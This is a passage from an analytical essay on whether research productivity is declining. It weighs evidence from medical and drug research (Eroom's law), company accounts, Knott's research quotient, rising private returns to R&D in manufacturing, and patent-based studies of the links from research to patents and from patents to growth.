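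Alston and Pardey also cite a review of 492 studies that concludes the returns to farm research are as high as ever. But these are returns on the money spent, which can stay high while research productivity falls. In *Has the golden age of American farm productivity growth ended?* (2022), Alston and Pardey found a lasting slowdown in American farm productivity growth. According to Clancy, measures of farm technology that go beyond yields also show a slowdown, and neither climate change nor pests easily explains it.

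### Years of life saved

Medical research is harder to measure because its purpose is to prevent illness and death. To calculate the years of life saved by progress against a disease, Bloom and colleagues multiply the share of deaths it causes, the years of life an average victim loses, and the percentage fall in its death rate. Suppose a disease causes a quarter of all deaths and its average victim loses 12 years of life. If its death rate falls by 2%, the gain is 0.25 × 12 × 0.02, or 0.06 years per person, which is 60 years of life per thousand people.

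Data on spending by disease are scarce, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by the number of scientific publications on each disease and, more narrowly, by the number that report clinical trials. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for all cancers fell by a factor of only 1.2 on the first measure but 4.8 on the second. For breast cancer, the factors were 8.2 and 22.6. For heart disease, between 1968 and 2011, they were 5.3 and 25.3.

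Most of these falls come from the growth in publications, which was much faster for those on trials. Cancer publications rose 3.5-fold, while publications on cancer trials rose 14-fold. Part of the growth in trials may reflect doctors testing treatments in formal trials where they once relied on less formal judgement, in which case the number of trials overstates the growth of effort. The results per publication seem the safer guide, and for cancer as a whole they show hardly any decline.

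The productivity of research on breast cancer, and on cancer in general, rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. In the mid-1980s, each published trial on breast cancer was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was below one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas get easier to find at first and harder later.

The method may partly explain the rise and fall. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues use the share of patients who die within five years of diagnosis. Screening finds tumours earlier, so more patients survive five years after diagnosis even if they die at the same age as before. A wave of new screening could therefore look like a burst of successful research. Medical research also takes years to reach patients, so papers published in the early 1980s contributed little to the gains of those years.

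Guzey and colleagues found another problem in the code behind the paper. Bloom and colleagues measure progress against heart disease by the death rate in the whole population, which counts prevention, but measure progress against cancer by the death rate among patients, which leaves prevention out. According to a comment in the code, deaths from breast cancer in the population had risen between 1975 and the early 1990s, probably because people who would once have died of something else were living long enough to get cancer. That is a sensible reason to look at patients, and a large share of the progress against heart disease does come from prevention. But the cancer and heart disease figures measure different things, and choosing the method after seeing the data makes both less convincing.

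### New drugs per dollar

The best-known evidence of declining research productivity in medicine is Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) gave the trend this name in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall over sixty years. By 2010 each new drug cost an average of $2.17 billion in research, including the cost of failures, according to *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a Soft Machines blog post on the paper.

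Bloom and colleagues find a decline of 3.5% a year between 1970 and the mid-2010s, compared with more than 7% a year for Eroom's law. Part of the difference comes from dividing research spending by wages instead of prices, but the end date matters more. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, or over 6% a year, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 it was down only 5-fold from 1970.

Scannell and colleagues' explanations include what they call the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new song would struggle to sell if it had to be better than the Beatles' whole catalogue, which everyone could get for almost nothing. New drugs face similar competition from old ones whose patents have expired. Regulators have also become stricter, and companies have come to rely on screening many chemicals against a single molecular target, although scientists often don't understand the disease well enough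 to know whether the target matters.

Scannell developed the argument in the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Drugs without patent protection often cost about a tenth of the branded version, and their share of American prescriptions has risen from a third in 1994 to over 90% now. Companies may well be able to find a better antidepressant, but proving that it beats a cheap one may not be worth the cost. They therefore move to illnesses like advanced Alzheimer's disease, where earlier research has mostly failed.

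Those illnesses also lack good laboratory tests of potential drugs. Tests on animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure reliably predicted which drugs would work in people, so researchers found good drugs and companies then had little further use for the tests. For Alzheimer's and many cancers, a drug's success in the laboratory is a poor predictor of its success in patients. Scannell argues that a test's accuracy usually matters more than being able to run a hundred times as many tests. This would explain how drug discovery became less efficient while DNA sequencing and chemical screening became far cheaper.

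On this account, the industry hasn't run out of ideas. Scientists can easily propose treatments for Alzheimer's disease, but they cannot tell cheaply which ones work. This is still a form of depletion, because earlier success pushed research towards harder problems. Stricter regulation is different, because part of the extra money buys better evidence that a drug is safe and effective, which a count of approvals doesn't measure.

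The fall in drug approvals per research dollar seems to have stopped around 2010. American approvals had varied between 20 and 30 a year and have since roughly doubled, according to Scannell's OECD essay. A rough calculation in *Talking About Eroom's Law*, a personal blog, shows about 0.4 approvals per billion dollars in 2012–15 and a small rise by 2024. If Eroom's law had continued, the cost of a new drug would have risen from $2.17 billion in 2010 to about $6 billion by 2023, before inflation. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review covering the 200 largest drug companies, puts the cost at more than $3.5 billion. The two figures come from different methods, but they are too far apart to fit a continued halving of approvals per dollar every nine years.

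The number of approvals overstates the recovery, because many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases and so each helps fewer people. Genetics has made it easier to match drugs to patients with these diseases. The 2024 review finds that efficiency has stabilised but that the industry's difficulties continue. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025. Success rates held steady, but development took as long as at any time in the past decade.

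Financial returns have recovered more strongly. The consulting firm Deloitte estimates the return that large drug companies can expect on their research, based on forecast sales of drugs in late development. In its report *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, this return rises from 4.3% a year in 2023 to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes, it would have been 2.9%. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP boom* attributes around 70% of forecast sales to about 9% of the products in late development. The recovery therefore depends on a few very large markets and is weak evidence of how hard it is to discover a typical drug.

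Other recent figures show no sign of a broad revival. An analyst interviewed by Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported that drugs launched in the previous seven years brought in 26% of prescription sales in 2025, down from 29% in 2020. The number of drugs in development fell by 3.9% at the start of 2026, the first fall in about thirty years, though Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* attributes part of the fall to a change in how the data were collected. Approvals per dollar have stopped falling but have regained only a small part of what they lost since 1950.

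### How far chosen cases can stand for all research

Bloom and colleagues chose their cases mainly because they could find data on both progress and research effort. They also considered the internal combustion engine, the speed of air travel, solar panels, the price of light and gene sequencing. They left out gene sequencing partly because better computer chips had helped make it cheaper, and they couldn't say how much chip research to count. Guzey and colleagues object that chip factories depend on computers too, so the same reasoning would exclude Moore's law.

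Gene sequencing is an awkward omission, because its cost has fallen even faster than that of computing. We can't tell whether its research productivity rose, because we don't know how much the research effort grew. But leaving out other technologies probably makes the case for constant research productivity look stronger. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1970s despite decades of aerospace research, and Bloom and colleagues mention aircraft speed as a technology where β may be large.

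The need for long records creates a more serious bias. A study that starts around 1970 can include only technologies that were already established enough for someone to keep statistics on them. If research often becomes more productive while a field is young and less productive later, as the cancer figures suggest, such a study will cover most fields when their research productivity is already falling. It will also miss recent fields, such as AI algorithms. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) raises a related worry about chips, where researchers are running into physical limits that other fields may not have.

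These cases count against Howitt and Peretto's theory, which requires research effort per product to stay roughly constant. In chips, corn and soybeans, that effort rose severalfold on every measure that Bloom and colleagues tried. These industries are large and important, so the theory needs supporting evidence from elsewhere.

These estimates are much too few to give a typical rate of decline in research productivity. They range from a rise of 1.3% a year for cotton to a fall of about 10% a year for corn and breast cancer, and most change by several percentage points when effort is measured differently. No one chose the technologies at random or weighted the estimates by their importance to the economy. For a broader sample, Bloom and colleagues turned to company accounts.

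## Evidence from the accounts of individual companies

Company accounts cover far more industries than the case studies. They also allow a test of a version of Howitt and Peretto's theory in which every firm makes its own product. In that version, if the number of chip makers had grown as fast as chip research, each firm could have kept the same number of researchers and the same research productivity, even though productivity fell for chips as a whole. Economists who have studied individual firms disagree about whether research has become less productive, partly because they measure different things.

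### Growth in sales, market value and jobs

Bloom and colleagues used Compustat, a database of the accounts of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Accounts show what a firm spends on research but not how many ideas it finds, so the researchers inferred the number of ideas from the firm's growth, reasoning that a firm with a better product or a cheaper process wins customers and hires more staff. Earlier studies support this reasoning, finding that a firm's share price tends to jump when it receives a patent and that firms with more patents tend to grow faster afterwards. Boeing and Hünermund later applied the same method to Germany and China.

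They began with 15,128 firms that had reported research spending since 1980, and left out the years 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis. A firm stayed in the sample only if it had at least three years of growth figures in a decade, grew on average over that decade, and met both conditions in two decades running. Research productivity fell on all four measures of growth:

| Measure of growth | Yearly change, firms followed for 2 decades | 3 decades | 4 decades |
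|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | −13.6% | −11.1% | −12.3% |
| Stock-market value | −12.2% | −9.2% | −8.8% |
| Employment | −10.3% | −14.5% | −11.5% |
| Sales per worker | −7.9% | −4.5% | −4.2% |

On average, research productivity fell by about 9% a year. At that rate, a firm needs about 15 times as many researchers as it did thirty years earlier to keep its sales growing at the same pace. Individual firms varied widely. Among the 1,712 firms in the two-decade sample for sales, research productivity rose in 22% and stayed roughly constant in only 3%.

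The rule that a firm must have grown could bias the results. Bloom and colleagues adopted it because innovation clearly doesn't cause a firm to shrink. But the rule excludes firms that went from growth to decline, which would have made the fall in research productivity steeper, as well as firms that recovered, which would have made it shallower. To test the rule, they kept the excluded firms in and replaced every growth rate below 1% with 1%. The three-decade sample for sales grew from 469 firms to 986, so the rule had excluded more than half of them. Research productivity still fell 7.9-fold, compared with 9.2-fold in the original sample. It fell 6-fold when they also capped the growth of an equal number of the fastest-growing firms.

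The ageing of firms is a more serious problem, and it also makes the German figures harder to interpret. Companies often join the stock market while they are growing fast, then slow down as they run out of new customers. In the three-decade sample for sales, research effort rose by 6.7% a year, so the other 4.4 points of the 11.1% decline came from slower sales growth. In the two-decade sample, slower growth accounts for half the decline, a much larger share than in the national accounts.

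Sales also rise when a firm buys a competitor or advertises more. Sales per worker should be less sensitive to such changes in size, and over three or four decades this measure shows research productivity falling by 4 to 5% a year, close to the national figure. But it has the weakest justification of the measures, because in many of the models behind this approach, a more productive firm expands until its sales per worker are no higher than any other firm's.

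The Compustat results are good evidence against constant research productivity within established firms, which is what Bloom and colleagues set out to test, but they are poor evidence of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. The method cannot distinguish a shortage of ideas from the normal slowdown in a successful company's growth.

### Whether companies have become worse at research

Anne Marie Knott, a professor of business at Washington University in St. Louis, agrees that companies get less from research than they used to but blames the companies. She measures a firm's ability with what she calls its research quotient, or RQ. It comes from an equation for the firm's revenue, which in simplified form is

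Y = K^a × L^b × R^c

where Y is revenue, K is capital, L is labour and R is research spending. RQ is the exponent c, the percentage by which revenue rises when the firm does 1% more research and changes nothing else. Economists call this the elasticity of revenue with respect to research. The average RQ is about 0.11, judging by figures in Knott and Vinokurova (2021), *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity*, a preliminary draft. A typical firm that did 10% more research would therefore earn about 1.1% more revenue.

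RQ does seem to capture something that matters to investors. In an article for R&D World, Knott calculates that $1,000 invested in the S&P 500 in 1981 would have grown to about $42,000 by the end of 2016. The same sum invested each year in the 50 companies with the highest RQ would have grown to almost twice as much. This is some evidence that RQ distinguishes good firms from bad ones, but it doesn't show that RQ can track changes in research over several decades.

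Knott's best-known claim is that companies' returns to research have fallen by 65%, but the sources disagree about what fell and when. Knott's *Is R&D Getting Harder, or Are Companies Just Getting Worse At It?* (2017), published in Harvard Business Review, describes a 65% fall in RQ over three decades. The R&D World article dates the fall from 1980. But Knott and Vinokurova's 65% is a fall in American GDP growth per research worker, starting in 1985. The number of research workers rose 2.5-fold, which alone would lower growth per worker by 60%.

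Knott and Vinokurova report that RQ itself fell by an average of 1.4% a year, a figure they take from Cummings and Knott (2018), *Outside CEOs and innovation*. That compounds to a fall of about 35% over thirty years, whereas a fall of 65% would require about 3.4% a year. It is therefore best to treat the 65% figure as another estimate of the national decline, and the fall in firms' RQ as much smaller and less certain.

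Knott looked at the company with the highest RQ in each year to find out whether research had become harder or companies had become worse at it. If research had become harder for everyone, she argued, the highest RQ should have fallen along with the average. In forty years of data on listed American firms, the highest RQ rose. It also rose within broad sectors such as manufacturing and services, but fell within narrow industries such as dental equipment. Knott concluded that opportunities run out within an industry, but companies can find more by creating new industries, as when personal computers replaced typewriters.

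The highest RQ in a group of firms is an unreliable measure because it depends on how many firms there are and how much they vary. If RQ followed a bell curve, the best of 100 firms would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If the number of firms grew from 100 to 1,000 while the average fell by half a standard deviation, the highest RQ would still typically rise. Errors in estimating RQ also inflate the highest value.

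Knott's result for narrow industries also makes it harder to blame management for a falling RQ. A dental equipment company that stays in its industry as opportunities run out will have a falling RQ even if its managers are as good as ever. Even if they should have moved into another field, the company is worse at research only because research in its own field has become harder.

Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, tested depletion more directly. They estimated how the production of new knowledge in American firms depends on existing knowledge, and found that it rises as existing knowledge grows. They therefore rejected depletion as an explanation for declining research productivity.

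If production means the absolute amount of new knowledge, the finding implies only that β is below 1, so research productivity could still be falling. With a β of 0.5, for instance, a team of fixed size would add 41% more knowledge each time the stock of knowledge doubled, but its addition as a percentage of that stock would fall by 29%.

Klüppel and Knott also found that research productivity kept declining from year to year after they accounted for each firm's knowledge and research staff. A decline common to all firms could mean that the whole world is using up its easier discoveries, which a firm's own stock of knowledge would not reflect. It could also mean that management has become worse everywhere, and this kind of comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

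Linking the decline to specific practices would be better evidence that companies are at fault, and Knott has tried to do this with several practices. Cummings and Knott found that a firm's research productivity declines under a chief executive hired from outside, which they attribute to outsiders knowing less about the firm's technology. Knott also blames the spread of financial management. When she worked at Hughes Aircraft, the company's new owner, General Motors, required her to forecast the return on a project that was twenty years from the market. Her forecast was 2,047%, which she calls defensible but ridiculous.

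Knott and Vinokurova found that the share of research-performing listed firms with a central laboratory rose from about 15% in 1975 to 35% in 1995. This is evidence against another popular explanation, that companies closed the central laboratories where they did their most ambitious research. The data come from directories of American industrial research that ended in the late 1990s, so they don't cover later closures. After matching firms with similar characteristics, Knott and Vinokurova also found that having a central laboratory lowered RQ by a negligible 0.004. Poor management may well have contributed to the decline, but these studies don't show that it matters more than depletion.

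### Rising returns in American manufacturing

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. They linked the Census Bureau's surveys of company research to its records of individual factories from 1976 to 2018, which gave them over 670,000 yearly observations. The data include many small and unlisted firms. They chose manufacturing because its productivity is easier to measure than that of services.

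They treat a firm's past research as a stock that grows with new spending and shrinks through obsolescence, the loss of commercial value when rivals bring out something better:

R next year = (1 − δ) × R this year + new research spending

Here R is the stock of accumulated research and δ (delta) is the obsolescence rate. With a stock of $100 million and an obsolescence rate of 15%, a firm must spend $15 million a year just to stand still. A second equation links the stock to the productivity of the firm's factories:

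log of TFP = e × log of R + other influences

The elasticity e is the percentage by which a factory's TFP rises when the firm's accumulated research rises by 1%. Ando and colleagues mostly used the firm's research spending in the previous year instead of its accumulated research, which makes little difference to the estimates. They found an elasticity of 0.010 in both 1977–91 and 1992–99, 0.013 in 2000–07 and 0.019 in 2008–18. Doubling a firm's research was associated with 0.7% higher TFP at its factories in 1977–99 and 1.3% higher TFP in 2008–18.

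More productive firms may be able to afford more research, which would make research look more effective than it is. To address this, Ando and colleagues repeated the estimate using the level of research predicted from changes in tax credits, and the elasticity again rose from 0.010 to 0.019. But the prediction also includes each firm's usual level of research, so it still reflects lasting differences between firms. A more convincing check compares each factory with itself at other times. This gives a much lower elasticity, but it still rises, from 0.001 to 0.010.

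The rising elasticity conflicts with Knott's falling RQ, which is also an elasticity. Ando and colleagues found a rise in a Compustat sample too, so Knott's use of listed firms does not explain the conflict. Knott estimates a separate elasticity for each firm, while Ando and colleagues estimate one for all firms in a period. Neither trend is secure until someone reconciles the two, but the census data are much more comprehensive.

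Ando and colleagues' findings conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than their paper's subtitle, "Ideas are not getting harder to find", suggests. Suppose that firms' accumulated research grows by 5% a year for forty years, which multiplies it by seven. With a constant elasticity, research would raise productivity by the same percentage every year, so productivity growth per unit of research would fall sevenfold. If the elasticity nearly doubled over that time, as Ando and colleagues estimate, growth per unit of research would still fall almost fourfold.

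The elasticity is closer in meaning to the return to research, r, which is also a percentage gain from 1% more research. A rising elasticity might therefore mean that r has risen and diminishing returns have weakened. But r covers everyone's technology, including what firms learn from one another, while the elasticity covers only a firm's own revenue from its own research. The elasticity was about twice the average in firms with the largest sales in their industry, and close to zero in firms with fewer than 100 workers. Since Ando and colleagues measure a factory's output by its revenue, some of the rise could come from dominant firms charging higher prices for their new products.

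They also doubt that managers could have missed a fall of 8 to 10% a year in their firms' research productivity. Managers have kept increasing their research budgets and rarely complain in trade publications that research has become less productive. But managers care about revenue per dollar of research, which can stay high while research productivity falls.

### From higher returns to faster obsolescence

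The marginal return to research spending is the elasticity multiplied by the ratio of sales to accumulated research. With an elasticity of 0.01, sales of $1 billion and a research stock of $100 million, one more dollar of accumulated research brings in 10 cents a year. The size of the stock depends on the obsolescence rate, which nobody knows, so Ando and colleagues calculated returns for a range of assumed rates:

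| Assumed obsolescence rate | 1976–91 | 1992–99 | 2000–07 | 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 15.1% | 16.5% |
| 15% | 8.8% | 5.8% | 21.6% | 23.5% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 7.4% | 28.7% | 31.1% |
| 30% | 16.0% | 10.6% | 44.7% | 48.3% |

Returns more than doubled at every assumed rate. But they fell in the 1990s and then rose almost fourfold in the following decade. The elasticity rose only about 1.5-fold in that decade, so most of the jump came from a higher ratio of sales to accumulated research. When averaging across firms, Ando and colleagues give a small laboratory as much weight as a large one of the same type, so their figures describe the typical firm better than the typical research dollar. American research spending has risen relative to output, so the return on the typical dollar probably rose by less.

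Ando and colleagues then ask why returns stayed high. A profitable opportunity should attract investment until it is no longer unusually profitable. If research became more effective, firms should have done more of it until the return on the last dollar fell back to its cost. That yearly cost is

price of research × (interest rate + obsolescence rate)

If the interest rate is 5% and research becomes obsolete at 15% a year, a dollar of accumulated research must earn 20 cents a year to cover its cost. If firms invest sensibly, a lasting rise in the marginal return means this cost has risen or something has kept firms from investing more.

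The price of research can't explain the rise. It has moved closely with prices in general, and tax breaks for research have become more generous. Between 1988 and 2018, the pay of scientists and engineers fell about 5% relative to other workers. Interest rates can't explain the rise either, since the yield on ten-year government bonds, after inflation, fell from 6.9% in 1982 to 1.2% in 2018. Share prices have been about as volatile as in the early 1980s, which suggests that investors haven't demanded more compensation for risk.

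Ando and colleagues also considered obstacles to investment. If expanding a research programme had become slower or more costly, firms' research budgets should have become more similar from one year to the next, but they became less similar. Large employers might also limit hiring to avoid pushing up researchers' wages. The study found no sign that this had become more common, and research has become less concentrated in a few firms within each state. After ruling out these explanations, Ando and colleagues conclude that obsolescence must have risen.

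The argument by elimination works only if it considers every alternative, and Knott's account of financial management suggests one that it omits. If executives insist on quick and predictable results, they will turn down research that would have paid off, and the return on the last dollar spent will stay high even if obsolescence has not changed.

Ando and colleagues therefore looked for direct evidence of rivalry. A firm has less reason to invest in research if it expects a rival to overtake it. For example, VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals, and Lotus overtook it in 1983 with a better product. If rivalry has intensified, firms should cut their own research more sharply than they used to when others in their industry do more.

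Firms did cut back when rivals had spent more the year before, and the effect was about 2.5 times as strong in 2008–18 as in 1977–91. But when the researchers also accounted for market share and a few other characteristics, the effect was no stronger in the 2000s than in 1977–91, and stood out only in 2008–18. Firms might also cut back because they can copy their rivals, but earlier work by Bessen and Wang found that rivals' patents had no such effect.

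From these results, Ando and colleagues estimate that obsolescence rose from about 12% a year in the first period to 32% in the last, after a dip to 8% in the 1990s. They describe the estimates as lower bounds, because some products go out of date for other reasons, such as bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic. The marginal return rose by between 10 percentage points, at an assumed rate of 10%, and 32 points, at 30%. The 19-point rise in obsolescence falls within that range, so they suggest that returns *after* obsolescence may have been stable.

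But each of those increases assumes that obsolescence did not change. If we use the estimated rate for each period, the marginal return rises from about 7.5% to about 50%. Subtracting obsolescence gives a loss of about 5% a year in the first period and a gain of almost 20% in the last. On these figures, faster obsolescence accounts for less than half of the rise, and firms in the 1980s were losing money on their last dollar of research. The levels are too uncertain to take literally, and Ando and colleagues are more confident about the trend than about the levels. Obsolescence has probably risen, but the evidence that it fully explains the higher returns is weak.

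### How firms can gain more while the economy gains less

Suppose two firms sell competing spreadsheet programs and each spends $10 million on research. At first, each firm's research adds $5 million a year to its sales, $4 million from customers who pay more for a better program and $1 million from customers who switch from the other firm. Later, the same spending adds $10 million a year, but only $3 million of that comes from improvements, and the other $7 million comes from customers who switch.

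Each firm's return on its own research has doubled, from 50% to 100%. But each now loses $7 million to the other's research, so its sales rise by only $3 million. Together the firms gain $6 million a year from $20 million of research, compared with $8 million before. Either firm would be worse off if it alone stopped, because it would still lose the $7 million.

Ando and colleagues estimate the elasticity mainly by comparing firms within the same industry. That comparison measures what a firm gains by doing more research than its rivals, but not what the firms lose to one another. So higher private returns don't imply that research contributes more to national growth, and they don't measure the social return.

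But obsolescence alone does not slow economic growth. When a better spreadsheet replaces VisiCalc, VisiCalc's owners lose their revenue, but people still know how to make spreadsheets. Ando and colleagues base their analysis on a model by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman in which each new product improves on the one it replaces. If each improvement is 10% and a new product arrives every five years, quality rises by 1.9% a year. If products arrive every three years, it rises by 3.2%. For growth to stay at 1.9% at that faster pace, each improvement would have to shrink to about 6%.

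In the spreadsheet example, too, the economy gains less in the later period only because the value of the improvements falls from $4 million to $3 million. If it had stayed at $4 million, the firms would have competed harder for customers, but the economy would have gained as much as before.

Ando and Bessen argue in a companion paper that rising obsolescence can reduce national growth for a time, even if research is as productive as ever. For instance, growth could slow without any shortage of ideas if more research went into replacing existing products and less into creating new kinds. Bloom and colleagues mention the similar possibility that established firms are moving towards "defensive" research to protect their markets. But if each replacement is now a smaller improvement than before, rivalry and the depletion of ideas may both play a part. Company accounts record how much revenue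 a new product brings in, but this doesn't measure the size of the improvement, because a firm can take a rival's customers with a small improvement as well as a large one.

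## Evidence on the steps from spending to patents and from patents to growth

A fall in research productivity can mean either that researchers find fewer ideas or that each idea adds less to growth. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2025) illustrates the second case with seeds. If breeders kept producing better varieties but farmers were slow to buy them, crop yields would stagnate and research productivity would appear to fall, even though the breeders were as inventive as before.

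Economists need a count of ideas to tell the two cases apart, and most who have tried use patents. Fort and colleagues did this on the largest scale in a paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated in May 2026. They estimate the link from research to patents and the link from patents to growth.

### From research to patents

The study uses Census Bureau records of nearly all private American employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Fort and colleagues matched 92% of the American patents to the firms that owned them by comparing the names and addresses on the patents with those in payroll tax records. The unmatched share grew over time, probably because more patents went to small firms, which are harder to trace. The patent count therefore slightly understates the growth of patenting. It stops with applications filed in 2016 because the Patent Office can take years to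 grant a patent.

Between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, firms' research spending rose 2.9-fold after adjusting for consumer price inflation, and patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their original level. The increase in patents per dollar would have been larger if Fort and colleagues had divided spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do.

Firms listed on the stock market produced fewer patents per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start. Their share of American patents fell from 63% to 55% over the same period. Manufacturers' share fell even more, from 78% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s. Most studies based on company accounts cover only listed firms or only manufacturers, so they leave out a growing part of American invention.

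Average patents per dollar can rise even if the last dollar buys very little. Fort and colleagues therefore also estimate how a firm's patents respond when it does more research, using an equation that in simplified form is

patents = baseline × (accumulated research)^η

The elasticity η (eta) is the percentage by which a firm's patents rise when its accumulated research rises by 1%. Fort and colleagues compared each firm with itself at other times and found that η rose from 0.26 in 1977–81 to about 0.5 in 2012–16. A firm that doubled its research would have gained about 20% more patents in the first period and about 40% more in the last. The surveys of research spending concentrate on large manufacturers, so they repeated the estimate with three measures based on payroll, such as firms' laboratory wages, and η rose on all three.

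The baseline in the equation can also change between periods, and a fall would mean that all firms were getting fewer patents for the same research. Fort and colleagues estimated the baseline in 18 ways and found a statistically significant, lasting decline in only two. One of these is the most direct comparison, of patents with research spending, and they accept that it gives some support to the view that patents have become harder to obtain. But that decline is hard to interpret on its own because the baseline describes a firm with almost no research. It therefore tends to fall whenever η rises, as the left end of a line drops when someone tilts the line upwards about its middle. η rose in both cases where the baseline fell.

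Growiec, McAdam and Mućk reached a similar result with national data in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. They studied American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and counted research equipment separately from research staff. They found that the productivity of research staff rose by about 1% a year, and that equipment and staff are poor substitutes, so hiring more scientists achieves little if the laboratory has too few instruments. They argue that equipment is the scarce input and that ideas themselves have not become harder to find.

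### Whether a patent is a constant unit of ideas

All of these results depend on a patent representing about as much of an idea in 2016 as it did in 1977. Firms can keep an invention secret instead of patenting it, and some do. If firms now patent a larger share of their discoveries, or divide one discovery among several patents, patents per research dollar will rise even if they discover no more per dollar.

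Firms had good reasons to patent more. In 1982 Congress sent patent appeals to a single new court, which was more favorable to patent owners than the courts that had heard those appeals before. In the 1990s, judges made it much easier to patent software and business methods, though the Supreme Court made it harder again in 2014. Stronger patents are also more useful in disputes with rivals. A firm with thousands of them can threaten to sue a rival, or deter a rival from suing, even if few of them protect anything it sells.

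When Fort and colleagues estimate η, they adjust for changes that affect all firms equally in a given period, which should include many changes in the law. The simple ratio of patents to dollars does not include this adjustment, and the adjustment does not fully account for changes that mattered more in some fields than in others. Most of the growth in American patenting has come from electrical engineering, which includes computing, telecommunications and semiconductors. Patenting to block or bargain with rivals is especially common in these fields.

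Fort and colleagues check for a decline in patent quality by counting how often later patents cite each one in its first five years. They leave out citations from the same firm's patents, because these may belong to a "thicket" of overlapping patents designed to keep competitors out. Citations per research dollar rose steadily and then levelled off in the last decade of the data. But as the number of patents grows, more documents can cite an earlier one, so a patent of unchanged importance may collect more citations than it would have in 1980. The legal changes that inflate patent counts can therefore inflate citation counts too.

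The other check uses "breakthrough" patents, which Bryan Kelly and colleagues identify by their wording. A patent scores highly if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that it influenced other inventors. Breakthroughs are the top 5% of all patents since 1836, and according to Asterisk they include the telephone, the typewriter and frozen food. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell steeply, but ended the period higher than they started.

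Breakthroughs should be harder to inflate than ordinary patents, because a firm can't easily arrange for other inventors to follow it. But the method removes each year's average score before ranking the patents. If the typical patent became less original throughout the economy, that adjustment would hide much of the change. Breakthrough counts are better suited to showing which years and firms produced exceptional patents than to showing whether patents in general have become more trivial. (Work on how disruptive patents are, which also relies on citations, reaches a gloomier conclusion.)

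By contrast, an earlier version of the study found that the stock-market value of the average patent had fallen, according to Asterisk. The Asterisk essay concludes that firms make better technology than before but earn less from it. A simpler reading is that the average patent now contains a smaller idea. Share prices show that the average patent's commercial value has not been constant, but they can't show which reading is right, because a patent's value to investors depends on competition and market size as well as on the invention.

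### From patents to growth

Fort and colleagues' best defence of patents comes from the link between patents and growth. If patents had become trivial, firms should gain less growth from adding to their patent stock than they once did. To test this, they compared the growth of each firm's patent stock over five years with the growth of its sales per worker, allowing for the firm's size and age.

In 1977–82, a firm whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster than another's had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. The difference rose to 4.7 points in 1982–87 and has since varied between 2.3 and 4.4, with 3.7 in 2012–17. The link is more fairly described as steady since the early 1980s than as strengthening, which is how Fort and colleagues describe it. A steady link is enough for their argument, because a large decline in what patents contain should have weakened it.

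The test is less decisive than it appears, because a firm that is growing for some other reason may patent more simply because it has more products to protect and more money for lawyers. If growing firms increasingly patented defensively, the link between patents and growth could stay strong while the patents became less inventive. Fort and colleagues do not claim that the estimates are causal.

They also estimated how much of patenting firms' total sales growth each factor predicts. This version accounts for employment directly, which lowers the estimated effect of patents, since a firm may hire people because it has a new product to sell. The table gives percentage points of growth over each five-year period, with some differences due to rounding.

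| Period | Total sales growth | Predicted by patents | Predicted by employment | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents predict about a quarter of all growth over the forty years, and their contribution shows no clear trend. The remaining growth, which did not depend on firms' own patents, averaged 9 points per period between 1982 and 2007, then turned slightly negative. Its peak in 1987–92 is partly an artefact, because the economic census began to cover finance in 1992. The paper's title is based on the contrast between the steady contribution of patents and the disappearance of this other growth.

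Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now learn less from one another's ideas. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, offers other possible explanations. Slower growth of the labour force has reduced the number of new companies, and established firms use regulation and political connections to protect themselves. Offshoring may also contribute, because the data include sales only by firms' American establishments. If a company designs a product in California and moves its factory abroad, the data no longer include some of the sales that the design makes possible.

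The kind of rivalry that Ando and colleagues describe could produce the same pattern. If new patents help a firm mainly by taking customers from competitors, the firms with the most new patents will grow fastest. The link between patents and growth will then look strong, but the competitors' losses will appear in the part of growth that patents don't explain. In that case, firms' own patents would not reliably show how much research adds to the economy.

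### The case for depletion after the patent evidence

The study's numbers are consistent with the view that ideas are getting harder to find. Research spending nearly tripled, but the growth that patents predicted fell from about 2.5 percentage points per period in the first decade to 2 in the last, so growth from patents per research dollar fell by more than half. In Romer's model, tripling research should triple the growth from ideas, but Fort and colleagues find no increase.

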